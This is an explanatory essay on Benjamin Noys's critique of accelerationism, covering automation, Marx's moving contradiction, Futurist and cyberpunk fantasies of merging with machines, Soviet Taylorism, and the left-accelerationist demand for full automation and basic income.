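# Benjamin Noys on automation, labor and the wish to merge with machines

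## Noys's starting point: why labor is a problem that machines do not solve

Benjamin Noys, born in 1969, is a British critical theorist and a professor at the University of Chichester. He gave accelerationism its current name but opposes it. Accelerationism is the view that the way beyond capitalism is to intensify its technological and economic forces instead of resisting them. In *Malign Velocities* (2014), a short book on the history of this view, Noys argues that dreams of speeding through capitalism to a world without work are a reaction to how bad work is and offer no way out of it. The book's real topic is therefore labor, and in particular why two centuries of labor-saving machinery have left so much of it to do.

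### How accelerationism got its name

Noys took a science degree at Brunel University and a doctorate at Sussex, according to Wikipedia's *Benjamin Noys*. In the early 1990s, while writing a thesis on the French writer Georges Bataille, he came across the work of Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick who wanted market forces to run on until they escaped all control. Noys was also reading about the New Right, the free-market conservatism of the Thatcher years, with its talk of dissolving the state. He linked Land's thought to the New Right in the phrase "Deleuzian Thatcherism", which refers to Gilles Deleuze, the French philosopher who heavily influenced Land.

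Noys introduced the more precise label in *Accelerationism*, a blog post of October 20, 2008, presenting the word as his own coinage unless somebody had proposed it without his knowledge. He defined it as an exotic form of *la politique du pire*, the politics of "the worse the better". On this view, if capitalism produces the forces that dissolve it, its enemies should radicalize capitalism. Noys already saw "definite problems" with this as a political strategy, and preferred Walter Benjamin's image of revolution as the human race reaching for the emergency brake. The term appeared in print in his book *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010). The review essay *A Marxist heresy* explains that in the book, accelerationism was one branch of a wider "affirmationism" that Noys criticized in recent continental philosophy.

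The word had already appeared in Roger Zelazny's science fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967). Noys had read the novel and says he borrowed the word unconsciously. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams adopted the label for their own program in 2013. In the Verso Books interview *Beyond Endless Winter*, Srnicek also credits Noys with coining it as a critical term.

### The French texts of the 1970s

The book starts from three French works, each of which tried to go further than the last. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari described capitalism as a system that breaks up inherited codes and ties, a process they called deterritorialization, and then partly restores them. They asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or go further in the direction it was already taking, and answered, with a phrase from Nietzsche, that they should "accelerate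 the process". Jean-François Lyotard replied in *Libidinal Economy* (1974) that they still believed in a desire that capitalism had not shaped, and that no such desire exists. He applied this to the industrial working class, writing that the English unemployed who went into the mines and foundries "enjoyed the mad destruction of their organic body" and enjoyed losing their villages and families too. The French term for this is *jouissance*, an enjoyment so intense that it cannot be told apart from pain. Jean Baudrillard, in *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976), accused all three of nostalgia for desire and held that only death could reverse the system. Noys counts Baudrillard as a partial case because he distrusted the cult of production that he found in the others.

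Lyotard lost most of his friends on the left over this passage, and he later called the work his "evil book". The passage is hard to believe as history, because English factory workers campaigned for decades to shorten the working day. Noys points out that Marx welcomed such struggles and never argued that worse factory conditions would be good because they would drive people to revolt. Noys still values accelerationist writing such as Lyotard's for its close attention to what work does to the body and how people bear it, which he thinks is worth more than its politics.

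### The moving contradiction

Noys draws on Marx to explain why work stays so bad while machines keep improving. The explanation depends on the difference between living labor, the work people do now, and dead labor, past work stored in machines. In Marx's theory, the value of a commodity depends on the labor time that society needs to make it. A machine only passes on the value of the labor that built it, a little with each product. Only living labor adds new value, and profit is the part of that new value that workers do not get back as wages.

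But competition gives each firm a reason to cut the labor on which all firms' profits depend, because a firm that makes the same goods with fewer paid hours can undersell its rivals. In the *Grundrisse* (1993 edition), a set of notebooks from 1857–8, Marx described how the division of labor makes each task more mechanical until a mechanism can take it over: "What was the living worker's activity becomes the activity of the machine." He called capital "the moving contradiction" because it reduces labor time to a minimum while keeping it as the "sole measure and source of wealth". Noys quotes the passage in his introduction and names the book's conclusion after it.

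The following example uses Marx's assumptions and illustrative figures that do not come from Noys. A firm employs 100 workers for 8 hours a day, and they make 800 articles. They add 800 hours of value. The goods their wages buy took 400 hours to make, so the firm's surplus is 400 hours. The example omits raw materials because they pass on their value unchanged. The firm then buys a machine with which 40 workers can make the same 800 articles, and which loses 80 hours' worth of value a day through wear. The 40 workers add 320 hours of value and receive 160 in wages, so they produce a surplus of 160 hours.

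The first firm to switch does not suffer from this apparently bad bargain while its rivals still use the old method. An article still sells for the equivalent of one hour of labor, so the firm takes in 800 as before. Once every rival has the machine, the price falls to the equivalent of half an hour.

| Hours of labor per day | Before the machine | One firm has it | All firms have it |
|---|---|---|---|
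| Workers in the firm | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Value of sales | 800 | 800 | 400 |
| Machine wear | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Wages | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Surplus the firm keeps | 400 | 560 | 160 |

Each firm gains by automating early, but once they have all done it, each ends up with less surplus. Cheaper goods may in time lower wages, which raises the surplus from each worker, but even if the 40 lived on nothing, they could not add more than 320 hours, and the old surplus was 400. To get back to 400 at the old ratio, the firm would have to employ 100 people again and find buyers for 2,000 articles a day instead of 800. This is why capital refuses people work at one moment and makes extreme demands on them for it at another, a pattern Noys remarks on in his conclusion.

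Sixty people have meanwhile lost their wages and still have to pay rent. Noys uses the "impossibility" of labor to mean that a job cannot secure both a living and a recognized place as a citizen, as society expects it to. His evidence is Franco Barchiesi's study of workers in South Africa after apartheid. Employment was the condition of citizenship there, but private health care, transport and housing left even people with jobs unable to live on what they earned. Barchiesi also found that this insecurity does not reliably push people to the left and can just as easily turn them against immigrants and people on welfare.

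Most economists reject the labor theory of value. They explain prices by supply and demand and treat machines as productive in their own right, so a factory without workers could keep earning profits for its owners. If they are right, the outcome in the bottom row of the table may never occur, because total profit is not tied to total hours worked. Marxists also have doubts about the "Fragment on Machines", the part of the *Grundrisse* that contains the moving contradiction. *Marx against Marx*, an article in the journal tripleC, argues that the Fragment treats labor and value too narrowly and departs from the main line of Marx's thought. Noys explicitly stays out of the long dispute over whether the rate of profit tends to fall.

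Much of Noys's case holds without the theory of value. Competing firms replace workers wherever a machine is cheaper. The hours saved belong to whoever owns the machine, and nothing in the market obliges the owner to return them as a shorter working day. People who live by wages lose their access to goods when they lose their jobs, however cheap the goods become. These claims are enough to show that machinery alone frees nobody from the need to work. The stronger claim that capital cannot do without living labor does depend on the theory, and so does the idea that capitalism contains a contradiction it cannot outgrow. Without that contradiction, the problem is a conflict over who gets the gains, which taxation or shared ownership might in principle settle.

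Marx himself drew the hopeful conclusion in the same notebooks that once direct labor is no longer the great source of wealth, labor time "must cease to be its measure", in a passage reproduced in For Work / Against Work's *Fragment on Machines*. A 2014 anthology of accelerationist writing opens with the Fragment, which is appealing because machinery seems to be undermining the wage system by itself. Noys sees no such automatic process. He writes in the introduction that the relief technology was supposed to bring "merely leaves less labor doing more work". In the example, 40 people now produce what 100 did, with the other 60 waiting to replace them if they slacken. He adds that many people work longer and harder than before, and that some carry their chains with them in the form of laptops and phones. He gives no figures, and the claim is better read as a remark about the intensity and reach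 of work than as a statistic about hours.

### A slowing economy and a culture of speed

Noys argued in 2014 that the economy had slowed since the 1970s, the reverse of what should have happened if machines were transforming production as fast as accelerationists believed. In his account, falling returns on investment drove firms and households into debt, while finance grew rapidly with the help of new computers. Finance looked dynamic, which hid the slowdown.

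The idea comes from Balakrishnan's *Speculations on the Stationary State*, a 2009 essay in *New Left Review*. Balakrishnan doubted that the financial crisis would make way for another round of growth, and thought a long drift towards the "stationary state" of the classical economists more likely. The left had often predicted that capitalism would collapse, but as Frase (2009) stressed in *Stagnation and the Steady State*, Balakrishnan saw no opposition strong enough to bring it down and so expected it to stagnate. Balakrishnan scorned the period's technical achievements, listing the internet and mobile phones alongside Walmart, Prada and subprime lending. He wrote that capitalist culture had become "an organized semblance of world-historic dynamism", a phrase that Noys borrows.

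For Noys, this explains why the French texts, oddly, celebrated the unstoppable energies of capitalism during the oil and productivity crises, just as the long downturn began. He accepts that people do feel rushed, because capital's drive to accumulate and its squeeze on labor shape everyday experience. But he argues that accelerationists were wrong to treat this feeling as a measure of what the economy could do.

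In his 2010 Eurozine essay *Apocalypse, Tendency, Crisis*, Noys first argued that accelerationism in general rests on economic deceleration. His later book repeats the sentence but limits it to "contemporary accelerationism", which is easier to defend. The Italian Futurists published their manifesto in praise of speed in 1909, after a decade of quick industrial growth, and Noys himself mentions a boom, though a local one, behind Land's writing of the 1990s. Slow growth therefore cannot be the general cause of the worship of speed, but it is a plausible background to the revivals of the 1970s and of the years after 2008.

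### Symptom and escape

Noys calls accelerationism a symptom, in a sense close to the psychoanalytic one, because it expresses a real distress in disguised form and gives the sufferer some enjoyment. The abstract of the second edition of *Malign Velocities* (2025) identifies the distress as "the misery and pain of labour under capitalism". The 2014 conclusion is harsher and more specific, calling the accelerationism of its day a "postgraduate disorder". Postgraduates enter the labor market late, often in debt, and see endless, trivial work ahead of them. A theory that turns this horror into the thrill of immersion in a machine obviously appeals to them.

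Explaining why accelerationists hold their view does not refute it, but Noys also argues against the view itself. The moving contradiction consists of replacing labor with machines, faster and faster, so doing more of this reproduces the problem. Marx wrote that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. Accelerationists want to smash this barrier. Noys answers in chapter 4 that capital depends on pushing against its own barriers, and that the wish to break through them is already part of how it works. This argument counts against anyone who would leave the market in charge, but it is weaker against those who want to first change who owns the machines.

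Noys rejects two imagined escapes from labor that follow from the contradiction. One is fusion, which he calls machinic integration, in which the worker becomes a component of the machine and keeps pace with it through repeated upgrades, as the Futurists and later Land's circle imagined. The other is replacement, in which people hand their labor over to the machine, a hope that Srnicek and Williams have since made into a political demand. In the example above, fusion would speed up the 40 workers who remain, while replacement would eliminate their jobs too. On Marx's assumptions, new value and the surplus would then fall to zero. Even on his critics' assumptions, 100 people would be without the wages they used to buy food.

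## Fusing the worker with the machine: Futurism and cyberpunk

The fusion of worker and machine exists mostly as a wish, so Noys studies it in writing and music. Chapter 3 of his book opens with Thomas Brinkmann's "Maschine" (1998), a German techno track that repeats a sample of a man saying he wants to be a machine, with arms for grabbing, legs for walking, "no pain" and "no thought". The wish could appeal to people whose jobs hurt or bore them. Noys follows it from the racing cars of 1909 to the computers of the 1990s.

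### The Futurist body

F. T. Marinetti, an Italian poet, launched Futurism with a manifesto in 1909. He declared a roaring racing car more beautiful than the *Victory of Samothrace*, the Greek statue in the Louvre, and promised to glorify war, "the only hygiene of the world", and "contempt for woman". Noys connects the love of machines, the love of war and the contempt for women, because the Futurists wanted a hard, mechanical male body and treated whatever was soft, liquid or organic as feminine. Valentine de Saint-Point kept this ideal in her reply, the "Manifesto of Futurist Woman" (1912), where she argued that women deserved the same disdain as men and that both sexes needed more virility. Marinetti also wrote that the wheels of "intense civilization" would crush the weak and the sick. Noys concludes that people could survive in such a world only by first letting speed turn them into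 war machines.

This ideal was easier to present as heroic in war than in work. Soldiers can win medals for injuries that bring factory workers no honor. Noys writes that war "can be flipped into heroism", while labor "remains more resistant". He draws on Walter Benjamin, who thought the Futurists made destruction beautiful because society blocked the peaceful use of its technology and they could not imagine redirecting it. As late as 1941, Marinetti and two collaborators wrote out a 1919 Milan street battle as a sum. In the battle, 500 Futurists, veterans, fascists and students had routed what they counted as 100,000 socialists and communists. They also added Mussolini's genius and Marinetti's imagination to the winning side of the sum. The arithmetic looks objective but, as Noys points out, it depends on great men, and factory work gives few people the chance to act as one.

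Wyndham Lewis, the English painter and novelist, recalled in his autobiography that Marinetti had tried to recruit him. Lewis answered, with an ethnic insult, that Italians made too much fuss about machines, and that England had had them for "a donkey's years". Marinetti replied that Lewis had never understood his machines because he had never known the intoxication of traveling a kilometer a minute. Lewis said he loathed anything that went too quickly, because then "it is not there". English express trains already ran much faster than a kilometer a minute, which is about 37 miles an hour.

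Noys thinks the exchange shows that people can experience machines as a familiar part of life as well as a shock. The English people who knew machines best were factory workers, who had been adapting their bodies and senses to them for generations before poets took up the idea. Lyotard made the same observation when he defended his claim that workers had enjoyed this adaptation. Noys adopts the observation but is more reserved about the enjoyment.

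Marinetti expected younger and stronger men to throw the Futurists "in the wastebasket, like useless manuscripts", and said he wanted this to happen. Noys compares this with the way employers discard worn-out workers and hire fresh ones. The Futurist replaces his soft body with a hardened one, which is then discarded too. This is only an analogy, since Noys cites no Futurist who had factory workers in mind, and plenty of artistic movements have expected successors to overtake them. But it points to a real flaw in the wish to merge with machines. Firms write off machines that wear out or go out of date, and a worker who became part of one could expect the same treatment.

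Noys says he does not mean to use the Futurists' alliance with fascism to condemn accelerationism in advance, and he finds a similar dream on the left in the Soviet poet Aleksei Gastev. His argument about the replaceable body would apply equally to a peaceful democrat who was eager to merge with machines.

### The machine that controlled Natalija A.

Some people with schizophrenia believe that a machine already controls them, and this frightens them. Victor Tausk (1919), a Viennese psychoanalyst and follower of Freud, gave the classic description of this delusion in *The Origin of the Influencing Machine in Schizophrenia*. Patients said that distant enemies used cranks, levers, wheels and batteries to show them pictures, move their bodies, or put thoughts into their heads and drain them out again. They first felt that their face, limbs or thoughts had become strange, then blamed an outside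 influence, and in some cases finally came to believe in a machine that explained how the influence worked.

The main case, in Noys's retelling, was Natalija A., a 31-year-old former philosophy student. The machine that controlled her was shaped like her own body. Its trunk resembled a coffin lid lined with silk or velvet, it had batteries inside, and it seemed to have no head. Noys says that her former fiancé operated it, while the reference article *On the Origin of the 'Influencing Machine' in Schizophrenia* describes him as a suitor she had rejected. Tausk concluded that the machine was her body, which she had stopped recognizing as hers and projected into the outside world. Over time its limbs turned into drawings on the lid, and as it came to look less human, there was less danger that she would recognize herself in it.

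Deleuze and Guattari objected in *Anti-Oedipus* to treating such a machine as a symbol. They held that desire is a productive force and that its machines are real. They wanted to free the fragments of the self to make new connections, rather than lead the patient back to a single, whole self as psychoanalysts tried to do. Noys accepts this as a corrective to the psychoanalysts' insistence on wholeness, but thinks Deleuze and Guattari overlook the patient's fear. Marx had written that capitalism turns the worker into a "mere appendage" of the machine, and Natalija A. lived through something like this in her delusion. Noys uses the word "friction" to describe how her body and the machine never fit together smoothly.

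The case of Natalija A. is good evidence that closeness to a machine can feel like an assault, but poor evidence about the wish to fuse with one, which she did not have. Its link with industrial work is also uncertain. Tausk mentions a man named Staudenmayer who attributed each movement of his bowels to a separate demon, with no machine involved. *Being a Psycho Machine*, a German essay on these delusions, argues that patients use the technology of their own day to describe their experiences and explain them to others. If so, the machine gives patients a way to describe their estrangement, which may have an entirely different cause.

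Noys also draws on the boredom of most jobs, observing that people in dull factory and office work spend much of the day on sexual daydreams and talk. Daydreaming requires some distance from the task, because the mind has to be free to wander during the work. Fusing the worker with the machine is meant to close this distance by putting desire into the task itself, so that "Work would (finally) be sexy." But workers with no distance from their task can no longer daydream, and the desire that was supposed to enliven the work is lost in its repetition.

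This is why Noys calls integration "the fantasy of abolishing fantasy". Its believers imagine direct contact with the forces of production and do not notice that this is itself a fantasy. He finds the end point in Thomas Pynchon's novel *Gravity's Rainbow* (1973), in which a German officer loads his young lover into a V-2 rocket, making him part of a machine he cannot steer.

### Cyberpunk and "the meat"

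Noys argues that the computer has replaced the car as the machine through which most people experience speed, and that the Futurist wish to merge with machines is now directed at the computer. He calls the new version cyberpunk phuturism, borrowing the spelling from the Chicago acid house group Phuture. The term covers cyberpunk fiction, Detroit techno and the theory of Nick Land's circle.

William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) is the founding text of cyberpunk. Its hero, Case, is a hacker who used to plug his nervous system into cyberspace and looks down on the body as "meat". At the start of the novel he can no longer plug in, because he stole from his employers and they damaged his nerves with a toxin. Noys mistakenly describes this as a surgical punishment for a business failure. The correct version suits his argument better, because in it employers take away a disloyal worker's livelihood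 and leave him with only his body, which is worthless in his trade.

Other characters have improved their bodies, such as Molly, who has retractable blades in her fingers. The critic Joshua Clover wrote of the "thrill and threat of dematerialization" in the novel, and Noys adds that putting technology into the body is thrilling and threatening too. Surgery can go wrong, and people without the latest equipment fall behind. Later in the chapter he describes upgraded workers as "Labor 2.0, or 2.1, and so on", which implies that the upgrading never ends. An implant that every worker had would give nobody an advantage, just as a machine gives no firm an advantage once every firm has bought it.

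Noys values the novel because Gibson wavers between anxiety and approval. He points to the passage where Gibson compares Night City, the lawless district where Case lives, to an experiment by "a bored researcher" who keeps a thumb on the fast-forward button. The image puts someone in control, whereas enthusiasts for the free market like to think that nobody steers it.

### Robots and speed-up in Detroit

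Derrick May, Juan Atkins and Kevin Saunderson, who met at high school in a suburb of Detroit, pioneered techno in the 1980s. They made it faster than disco and house and removed most of the singing. Noys hears it as a deliberate break with Motown, which had been the sound of the city's assembly-line years, and as an imitation of the robots that had replaced people at Ford. He considers May's "It Is What It Is" (1988) the high point of the form. He leaves open whether the musicians were escaping from labor or facing its loss, in a city where unemployment looked permanent.

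Noys draws on *Detroit: I Do Mind Dying*, a history by Dan Georgakas and Marvin Surkin, for the views of radical Black auto workers in the 1970s, whose own name for automation combined the word with a racial slur. They said that managers were forcing up output in unsafe conditions, and that much of the supposed high technology was the old practice of running the line faster. This complicates the idea of fusing with machines, because on the shop floor "keeping pace with the machine" can simply mean that a manager has turned up the speed. The complaint predates techno by a decade or so, and it is compatible with Noys's own statement that the later robots replaced workers, since a plant can cut some jobs and make the remaining workers go faster.

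A later Detroit duo, Drexciya, connected the machine sound to the history of the slave trade. On their 1997 album *The Quest*, they explained that they were named after an imaginary underwater country whose people descend from the unborn children of pregnant African women whom slavers threw overboard. Noys connects these women with the workers whom Detroit's factories used and then abandoned. He suggests that listeners could hear techno's repetitions as disrupting the smooth future that accelerationists find in the music.

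### Nick Land and the Shoggoth

Nick Land and the cultural theorist Sadie Plant set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at Warwick in 1995. Land mixed science fiction, rave culture and the philosophy of Deleuze and Guattari in prose where "impending human extinction becomes accessible as a dance floor". Like the historian Fernand Braudel before him, he also separated the market from capitalism. Braudel did so to praise local, face-to-face markets over the monopolies of big capital. According to Noys, Land kept the opposition but gave his market the speculative, opaque character that Braudel had disliked in capitalism.

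In this scheme, workers have no future as workers. Land wrote in his essay "Meltdown" that industrial machines dismantle the proletariat, "displacing it in the direction of cyborg hybridization", and in "No Future" (1995) that the labor market "blurs into meatgrinder". Noys reads this as an attempt to end the moving contradiction by absorbing living labor into the machine. He objects that it puts Land on the side of managers who want to revive growth by shedding workers. He adds that somebody has to remain to experience and report the dissolution of the self, and that a cult of personality grew up around Land while he called for the end of personality. That remark is more of a tease than a refutation, since Land could answer that he was describing a process still under way.

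Noys says that Land pictures capitalism as the summoning of a Shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's novella *At the Mountains of Madness* (1931). The Shoggoth is a huge black mass of bubbles and temporary eyes that bears down on explorers in an Antarctic tunnel, and Land wants people to welcome it. Noys points out that in the story the Shoggoths were laborers. An ancient alien race engineered them as beasts of burden and defeated them after they developed some intelligence and rebelled. Accelerationists who borrow the monster for its speed and fluidity leave out this "literally monstrous class struggle".

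This is Noys's best reading, because the history is in the plot and he needs no theory of the unconscious to find it. A defender of Land could reply that the rebellion makes the image apt, since capital is the slave that rises against its human makers. But this puts capital in the worker's role, which is exactly what Noys objects to.

Noys asks for "a restoration of the sense of friction" instead of immersion. By friction he means whatever keeps the integration of people and machines from running smoothly, including the body's own resistance, sabotage and strikes. He says people are already deeply involved in actual and potential integrations, and he does not want a return to some unspoiled human nature. His example of the opposite of friction is another Lovecraft story, in which a human brain in a metal cylinder reports that "All transitions are painless". The idea of friction is useful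 because it draws attention to where workers still have bargaining power. But Noys does not explain how to distinguish friction worth keeping from friction workers would gladly lose, such as the strain a tool puts on the wrist.

### How much can art show?

Most people who use machines want practical things from them, such as clean clothes from a washing machine or clearer sound from a hearing aid, and have no wish to become one. The manifestos, novels and records in the book come from people with unusual tastes, and Noys says he chose certain moments rather than attempting an exhaustive account. He also admits that explicit accelerationists are "fairly rare", although he thinks many theorists and activists share their taste for speed.

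Tausk met the same difficulty when he generalized from one patient. He replied that typical cases can be a barrier to understanding, and that a deviation from type may be "a window in the wall". Noys treats accelerationism in much the same way, as an extreme case that is useful for diagnosis. An extreme case can show what a wish consists of but not how many people share it, so Noys would need surveys or interviews with workers to support his broader remarks about what capitalism does to desire. The lack of such evidence does less damage to his case against the accelerationists themselves. *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) defines accelerationism as a "cultural movement", and art is reasonable evidence about a cultural movement.

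Noys writes in the preface that he cannot deny the appeal of accelerationism, "particularly as an aesthetic", and his pages on techno read like a fan's. Other admirers of this art might say that he makes too much of labor. Kodwo Eshun, a British writer on music, used the term "sonic fiction" for music that is itself science fiction. As *China's Sonic Fictions* explains, Eshun located the science fiction of Africa and its diaspora above all in music. He rejected the usual history of electronic music, which runs from the composer Karlheinz Stockhausen through the German group Kraftwerk to Detroit. Noys relies on part of that history when he follows the machine theme "from Kraftwerk through Detroit to Sheffield". In Eshun's view, Detroit's musicians were inventing their own futures, and a listener who hears mainly Ford's robots in their records misses most of what they made.

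Noys has a partial reply, since he names the funk of Parliament and Funkadelic among techno's sources and cites an essay by Eshun for the story of Drexciya. The techno musician Juan Atkins also made the link with the car plants himself, saying in the 1980s that he was probably more interested in Ford's robots than in the music of Berry Gordy, Motown's founder.

Steven Shaviro, an American critic, defends the art differently in *No Speed Limit* (2015), which has a chapter on accelerationist aesthetics. He doubts that accelerationism works as a political strategy but values it in art, where nobody has to claim that making things worse will bring capitalism down. A novelist can follow capitalism's worst tendencies to the end and give readers the grim relief of seeing them plainly. Noys could accept much of this, since he too values the accelerationists' attention to work more than their politics.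 He would disagree about the pleasure, because he thinks the thrill of immersion draws people to the politics. Shaviro's distinction between art and political strategy works better as a defense of Gibson, who only wrote a novel, than of Land, who meant his theoretical fictions to create the future they predicted.

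## Ending work through machines: the Soviet precedent and the demand for full automation

After the revolution of 1917, Russian communists could try to use machines without capitalists. In chapter 2 of his book, Noys describes their hope that workers would direct the machines and use them to shorten the working day. He calls this communist accelerationism. His main example is Aleksei Gastev (1882–1939), a metalworker and poet who gave up poetry to study how people work.

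### Gastev and the Soviet speed-up

Gastev had operated lathes and repaired trams. In his poem "Factory Whistles" (1913), a crowd marches to "the iron tempo". In "Express", which he wrote in exile before the revolution, a train crosses a future Siberia covered with factories, and people melt the Arctic ice cap. On August 12, 1920, he founded the Central Institute of Labor to put his ideas into practice. He admired Henry Ford's assembly lines and the methods of Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who broke jobs into small motions so that managers could get more work out of each person.

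Before the First World War, Lenin described Taylor's system as "man's enslavement by the machine". By 1918 he thought socialists could adopt it. If workers produced more in each hour, they could stop earlier and spend the time saved running the new state. Noys condenses this hope into the formula "Taylor + Fourier = Communism". Charles Fourier was a French utopian socialist who wanted to make work so attractive that people would do it gladly. But Noys notes that this efficient work needs managers to measure and direct it, and that they may end up dominating the state.

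Gastev's writing can be chilling. He looked forward to workers who would express themselves through a pressure gauge instead of screams or laughter, and he suggested identifying them by letters or numbers. Yevgeny Zamyatin mocked such ideas in his novel *We* (1921), whose hero, D-503, worships Taylor. Noys reads Gastev more generously, drawing on historians who stress that he wanted to prevent accidents and spare workers effort, and that he saw the worker as a creative participant in production.

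Stalin's first five-year plan began in 1928 and finished in four years, with the help of "shock work", bursts of extreme effort to beat production targets. In Andrei Platonov's novel *The Foundation Pit*, written in 1930, a bear employed at a village forge sees a banner praising shock labor and hammers so frantically that he threatens to ruin the iron. Gastev tried to conform, but his careful measurement of tasks did not suit this kind of work. In 1938 the authorities closed his institute and arrested him for "counter-revolutionary terrorist activity". They sentenced him to death on April 14, 1939, and shot him the next day.

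Noys's best explanation of why the free time never arrived comes from the Marxist philosopher Chris Arthur, who observed that the Soviet economy hoarded labor instead of saving it. The state guaranteed employment, and factories kept spare workers so that they could rush to meet the plan's deadlines. Managers couldn't discipline workers with the threat of unemployment, as capitalist firms do, and the state used force instead. Noys cites the historian Kate Brown, who showed that the prison camps and internal passports controlled where people could live and work, as well as supplying forced labor. The preference for effort over efficiency outlived Stalin. At a Cuban planning conference in the 1960s, an adviser proposed getting the most output from the least effort, and President Osvaldo Dorticós objected that the revolutionary way was to use the maximum forces.

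The Soviet case is good evidence that taking machines away from capitalists does not by itself shorten the working day, because whoever controls the plan can use the hours saved to make more steel. But it is poor evidence about automation in a rich economy. Civil war had wrecked Russian industry, so Gastev lacked the machines to replace workers and had to make their bodies more efficient instead. Soviet workers also had no free unions or elections through which to claim the time they saved. Some of the harshest measures came from the emergency. Noys reports the historian Lars Lih's view that Trotsky's 1920 call to run labor on military lines came from blockade and exhaustion, not from a fantasy of instant communism.

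### The case for full automation

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek revived the socialist interest in planning and advanced machinery in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO FOR AN ACCELERATIONIST POLITICS* (2013). They begin with climate breakdown and argue that neoliberalism, the free-market order of recent decades, cannot produce a "more modern" future. As David Cunningham recounts in his review essay *A Marxist heresy*, they quote Lenin on the need for large-scale engineering and state planning. They also admire Cybersyn, a computer network for managing the Chilean economy that the British cybernetician Stafford Beer oversaw under President Salvador Allende. They want to "repurpose" the infrastructure that capitalism has built rather than smash it, using its logistics, software and factories for common ends.

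Their book *Inventing the Future* (2015) turned this outlook into a program. According to Newlove's *For a right not to work* (2016), the book expands on many of the manifesto's themes. Srnicek and Williams also attack what they call "folk politics", the left's preference for small, local and short-lived protest, and want the left to fight for large demands again. Their four demands are full automation, a shorter working week, a universal basic income and a weaker work ethic. In a 2017 talk, *Towards a Post-Work World*, Srnicek described the shorter week as "a 3 day weekend" and the change in work ethic as "an ethic of play".

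The case is strongest when the demands are combined. Automation alone would leave people without wages. A basic income, which the state pays to everyone whether or not they work, would let them live without a job and turn down bad ones. Employers would then have to pay more for dirty or boring work, which would give them a reason to automate it. A shorter working week would share out the remaining work, and a weaker work ethic would help people accept an income they had not earned by working.

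The earlier example of the automating firm shows both how far automation could shorten the working day and what stands in the way. Forty people working 8 hours could make what 100 had made before. If the firm kept all 100, each would need to work only 3.2 hours a day. On Marx's assumptions, however, full pay for 100 people would cost the equivalent of 400 hours of labor a day, and together they would now add only 320. The first firm to buy the machine could afford the shorter day while its rivals still used the old method, but its surplus would be 320 hours instead of the 560 it could keep by dismissing 60 people. Unless wage goods also became cheaper, the money for a general cut in hours would have to come from outside the firms, such as from taxes on wealth. This is why a basic income matters so much to the program and why it would meet resistance.

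Various governments and politicians were already discussing basic income when the book appeared. In the interview *Technology, capitalism, and the future of the left* (2018), Srnicek said that liberals tied it to work and the right wanted it to replace the welfare state, while nobody had made the Marxist case for it as a source of power for workers. He and Williams also broke with the labor movement's traditional goal of full employment. In *The future isn’t working*, an article for the British think tank IPPR, they asked whether full employment was still possible or even desirable.

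Williams still defends the main idea. In Typesetter's *Conditions Given Rise to the Collapse of Neoliberalism Have Not Changed* (2026), an interview for the book's Chinese edition, he said that technology alone was never going to bring about a world with less work, and that political movements would have to steer technology. But he regretted that the authors had cut the environmental crisis, largely for reasons of space, and that they had not said much more about capital and the need to confront it directly.

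### What Noys objected to in 2014

The first edition of *Malign Velocities* came out a year before *Inventing the Future*. In it, Noys responded to the manifesto, a talk by Williams and "On Cunning Automata", an essay in which Srnicek and Williams discussed computers that trade on financial markets. His objections therefore do not address the four demands as a program.

He first questions their distinction between speed and acceleration. Srnicek and Williams criticized Nick Land for wanting mere speed, a "brain-dead onrush" within the limits of capitalism, and said that real acceleration was "navigational" because it explored new possibilities. High-frequency trading is an awkward test of this distinction. Its programs buy and sell faster than any human can perceive, and Srnicek and Williams wrote with some awe that people were "too fleshy" to keep up, but they judged the programs stupid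 and could not endorse them. Noys concludes that their acceleration, unlike Land's, has no basis in anything capitalism is doing now.

The objection counts more against the word "acceleration" than against the politics, since someone can want to repurpose technology without admiring the fastest machine available. Cunningham makes nearly the same point when he argues that speeding up differs from steering and that "repurposing" is the manifesto's key term. He quotes the theorist Patricia Reed, who suspected that the manifesto would have been much less popular under a more accurate title about redesigning infrastructure and institutions.

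Noys next points out that the acceleration can begin only after a revolution. In "On Cunning Automata", the struggle between labor and capital leads to a "system-wide rupture", and new possibilities open up only afterwards. Acceleration therefore can't help to overcome capitalism. Noys also doubts that a free society would choose to accelerate, and cites the philosopher Theodor Adorno, who imagined that people might tire of development and leave some possibilities unused. The British philosopher Nina Power raised a related problem in *Decapitalism, Left Scarcity, and the State* (2015). She could not tell whether accelerationists expected technology to break up old institutions or political movements to take over the technology first. She argued that the order matters, because in vitro fertilization has not weakened the nuclear family as the feminist Shulamith Firestone hoped reproductive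 technology would.

*Inventing the Future* partly answers this objection. A government could introduce a small basic income or a four-day week without a revolution, and each might strengthen workers for later struggles. But the program still needs a movement strong enough to win reforms that employers would oppose, and Williams partly concedes the point when he wishes he had said more about confronting capital.

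The third complaint is that accelerationism is nostalgic. Srnicek and Williams wanted to recover the ambition of the space programs, and Noys thought they were filling an empty future with old dreams. In *Days of Phuture Past*, a talk he gave in Berlin in December 2013, he described accelerationism as "a nostalgia that poses itself against nostalgia". Cunningham agreed, adding Soviet cybernetics and Allende's Chile as further examples of past visions of the future. Srnicek and Williams are inconsistent in criticizing the left for looking backwards. But an old plan may still be a good one, and Noys himself takes his central image from 1940.

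Noys has since returned to left accelerationism without addressing the 2015 program in detail. Xenogothic's blog post *The Slow Cancellation of…* (2021) quotes a lecture in which Noys warned that a politics of past wounds and future utopias risks abandoning the present. The blogger replied that Williams had called for decisions in the present from the start. In the 2025 preface, which does not name *Inventing the Future*, Noys writes that left accelerationists share with Nietzsche an irrational faith in will and myth. That may describe the manifesto's style, but it is hard to see how it applies to a shorter working week.

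### Impossible labor and decommodification

Noys's alternative starts from the "impossible labor" that he recognized in Franco Barchiesi's study of South African workers. Barchiesi insisted that all work under capitalism, not just the openly casual or temporary work of the "precariat", is precarious because employers can withdraw it. A return to the steady factory jobs of the postwar decades would therefore not solve the problem, even if it were possible.

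Noys's practical proposal is decommodification, which means providing what people need, such as health care or housing, without making them buy it with wages. He supports campaigns to bring privatized services back under public control, protect welfare benefits and defend working conditions. He praises workers and students at the University of Sussex who jointly opposed outsourcing support staff to employers offering much worse contracts. He admits that such struggles are "unglamorous, especially compared to space travel", but people can take part in them now, and each success makes losing a job less dangerous.

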